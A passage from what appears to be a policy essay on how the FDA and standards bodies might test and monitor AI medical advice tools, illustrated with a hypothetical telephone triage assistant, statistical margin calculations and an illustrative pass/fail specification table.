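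A standard could avoid most of that by setting the highest acceptable rate of dangerous errors for each kind of harm and calculating the number of test cases from that rate. Halving the rate would double the number of cases a system must complete without a dangerous error, so the requirement would increase gradually with the severity of the harm. Companies would argue about the acceptable rate instead of the category, which would be a more useful public debate.

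### Monitoring in place of evidence before release

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for a decline in performance.

Innolitics argues strongly for trading studies before release for monitoring afterward. A study done months before release covers one version and one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers the version in use, includes patients nobody thought to recruit, and continues for as long as the product is in use. Much of the evidence on changes after release supports this argument. Innolitics has an interest in the trade, since it sells help with testing and FDA submissions and has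 campaigned for the change since 2024.

The argument against relying on monitoring is that it detects harm only after the harm has happened. Suppose the telephone assistant takes 1,000 calls a day and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000, and nurses review a random 1% of calls afterwards. They would find a dangerous call about once every 100 days, by which time about 100 callers would have received dangerous advice. Testing the assistant on 3,000 simulated calls before launch would take about 500 hours of work and have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, provided that the simulation reproduced it.

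The monitoring would also miss some faults. Repeating the benchmarks can show that a system has got worse, but a system that missed asthma attacks from the first day would show no change. A caller who is told to stay at home and then dies may have sounded satisfied on the recording. The company would need hospital and death records, as well as its own, to find that case.

Under this trade, companies would earn money sooner and spend less in advance. Patients who have no service now would get one earlier, and the regulator would receive more data from real use. But the first users would bear more of the risk, and hospitals might have to do some of the work. Small, rural and safety-net hospitals often have the most to gain from the product. However, 24x7, a magazine about medical equipment, reports that the American Hospital Association, answering an earlier FDA request, warned that these hospitals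 may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI.

Lenz writes that FDA guidance already allows data from after release to settle some doubts about effectiveness, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Without the power to make a company monitor and to stop sales if it doesn't, the FDA would be accepting a promise to monitor in place of evidence.

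How much testing an AI system needs before release depends largely on whether someone can catch its errors before they do harm. In the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, a physician approves every renewal, so the state learns from real cases while patients stay protected. This evidence can reasonably replace part of a study before release. Reviewing calls a month later can't replace tests for known dangers such as strokes, which are easy to simulate but can't be undone. Later review is better suited to mistakes that a follow-up call can correct and to faults that nobody could have foreseen.

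### What doctors and companies asked for

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper, whose advice differed widely. In its October response, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. Device makers could agree with that, but disagreement starts over how much evidence a given risk requires and who pays when the evidence is wrong.

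The association was more specific about AI agents that month. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, describes a framework under which such systems have to earn clinical authority through evidence. This is compatible with the FDA's approach, and it is more useful than a general rule that a doctor must always be involved, because evidence can in principle satisfy the framework's requirement. However, the framework doesn't specify what an agent should be compared against. An agent might earn authority when compared with current practice in a clinic with long queues, but not when compared with a specialist.

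Healthcare Dive's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be liable for these products. That would obviously benefit doctors and hospitals, but it would also give developers a financial reason to monitor their products for harm. If hospitals pay for the harm instead, developers save money by monitoring only as much as the rules require.

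The Chamber wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the tests. They know the products, and a regulator working alone would probably write tests that are outdated by the time they are released. But companies whose products will be tested shouldn't set the passing score. The federal health department told MedTech Dive that the feedback will inform future guidance.

### NIST and international standards

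The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on how to test AI rather than on which products to allow. In January 2026 it published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which guides testers through defining an evaluation's purpose, choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft fits the early part of the FDA's plan, but automated benchmarks can't establish what happens when a frightened person calls.

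A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, followed in February. It distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Testers often report the two as one. Accuracy on the wider range is always less certain, because another set of questions might have been harder. NIST recommends estimating it with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question, much as bar examiners do.

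The difference can be large. Suppose the telephone assistant takes 260 test cases three times each and gives the right advice in 90% of the 780 calls, with a correlation of 0.8 between calls on the same case. A fifth of the variation then comes from differences between runs, and the rest from differences between cases:

margin for these 260 cases ≈ 1.96 × √(0.018 ÷ 780) ≈ 0.9 points

margin for cases like them ≈ 1.96 × √(0.072 ÷ 260 + 0.018 ÷ 780) ≈ 3.4 points

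Running every case 30 times would shrink the first margin to about 0.3 points but leave the second at about 3.3 points. A company that wants to make a claim about future callers has to report the second margin, and can shrink it only by adding cases. If a standard requires "a margin of error" without specifying which one, a company could report the first and make it smaller by rerunning the same cases.

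International standards mostly cover how companies manage AI and how to calculate scores. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. A hospital could learn from a certificate that the maker of the telephone assistant has procedures for handling risk, but not how many heart attacks the assistant misses. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort cases into categories. It could help measure how well the assistant chooses between levels of care, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

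Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical standards that companies will use to show compliance with the AI Act. They missed their April 2025 deadline, and this delay was a main reason the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. None of these standards appears to set a required level of performance for professional advice, or a human baseline to compare it with. Each profession will probably have to set both, because acceptable errors in a tax return are very different from acceptable errors in a call about chest pain.

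### A specification for the telephone assistant

The table below shows what such a standard could contain for an assistant that advises the public with no nurse on the line. **All the thresholds are illustrative.** They use the invented figures above, in which nurses catch 91% of emergencies and 2% of callers have an emergency. "Shown to be" means the 95% range for the difference excludes a larger gap. An independent panel writes the answer key, and the company doesn't see the cases beforehand.

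| Claim | Measure | Comparator | Pass condition | Retest when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It recognises textbook emergencies | 300 different simulated calls | Answer key | No misses | The model, instructions or speech recognition change |
| It recognises unclear emergencies about as well as nurses | 1,500 simulated calls | Nurses on the current line, same cases | Shown to be less than 3 points worse | The same parts change, and every year |
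| It doesn't fill emergency departments | 2,000 simulated calls that are not emergencies | The same nurses | Needless referrals shown to be less than 3 points higher | Anyone adjusts it to be more or less cautious |
| It finds out what it needs to know | Share of decisive facts obtained from actors who reveal them only if asked | The same nurses | At least 90%, and no lower than the nurses' average | The questions or the length of calls change |
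| It hands over calls that it may get wrong | Share of its errors that fall among referred calls | The same number of calls referred at random | At least 70% of errors, with at most 20% of calls referred | The model or the mix of callers changes |
| It gives consistent advice | 260 cases, each run five times in different words | Fixed limit | Same level of urgency all five times in 95% of cases | The model or its settings change |
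| It serves each language group | 520 simulated emergencies per group | The largest group | Shown to be less than 5 points worse | The company adds a language, or complaints cluster in one group |
| It is safe in early use | First 10,000 real calls, with a nurse listening who can step in | Nurses' expected rate of 18 missed emergencies | At most 20 missed emergencies before the nurse steps in | A serious incident occurs |
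| It leaves callers better off | Randomised trial of whether callers reach the right level of care | Callers who use what is available now | An improvement too large to put down to chance | The existing service changes substantially |
| The public line performs as the tested system did | 500 unannounced calls from actors | The same cases in the original test | Shown to be less than 4 points worse | Every three months |

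The assistant has to meet every condition, because a good average could hide a failure in one row. But this means a good assistant could easily fail by chance. Four rows require the company to show that a difference is small. At these sample sizes, an assistant exactly as good as its comparator has only about an 80% chance of passing each of them, and a 41% chance of passing all four if the results are independent. With about two-thirds more cases, those chances rise to 95% and 81%.

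Unrestricted retries would make it easier for an inadequate assistant to pass by chance. An assistant that is worse than the nurses by the full three points has about a 2.5% chance of passing that row on one attempt, but about a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The standard should therefore require new cases for each attempt, a written account of what the company changed between attempts, and publication of every failed attempt alongside the pass.
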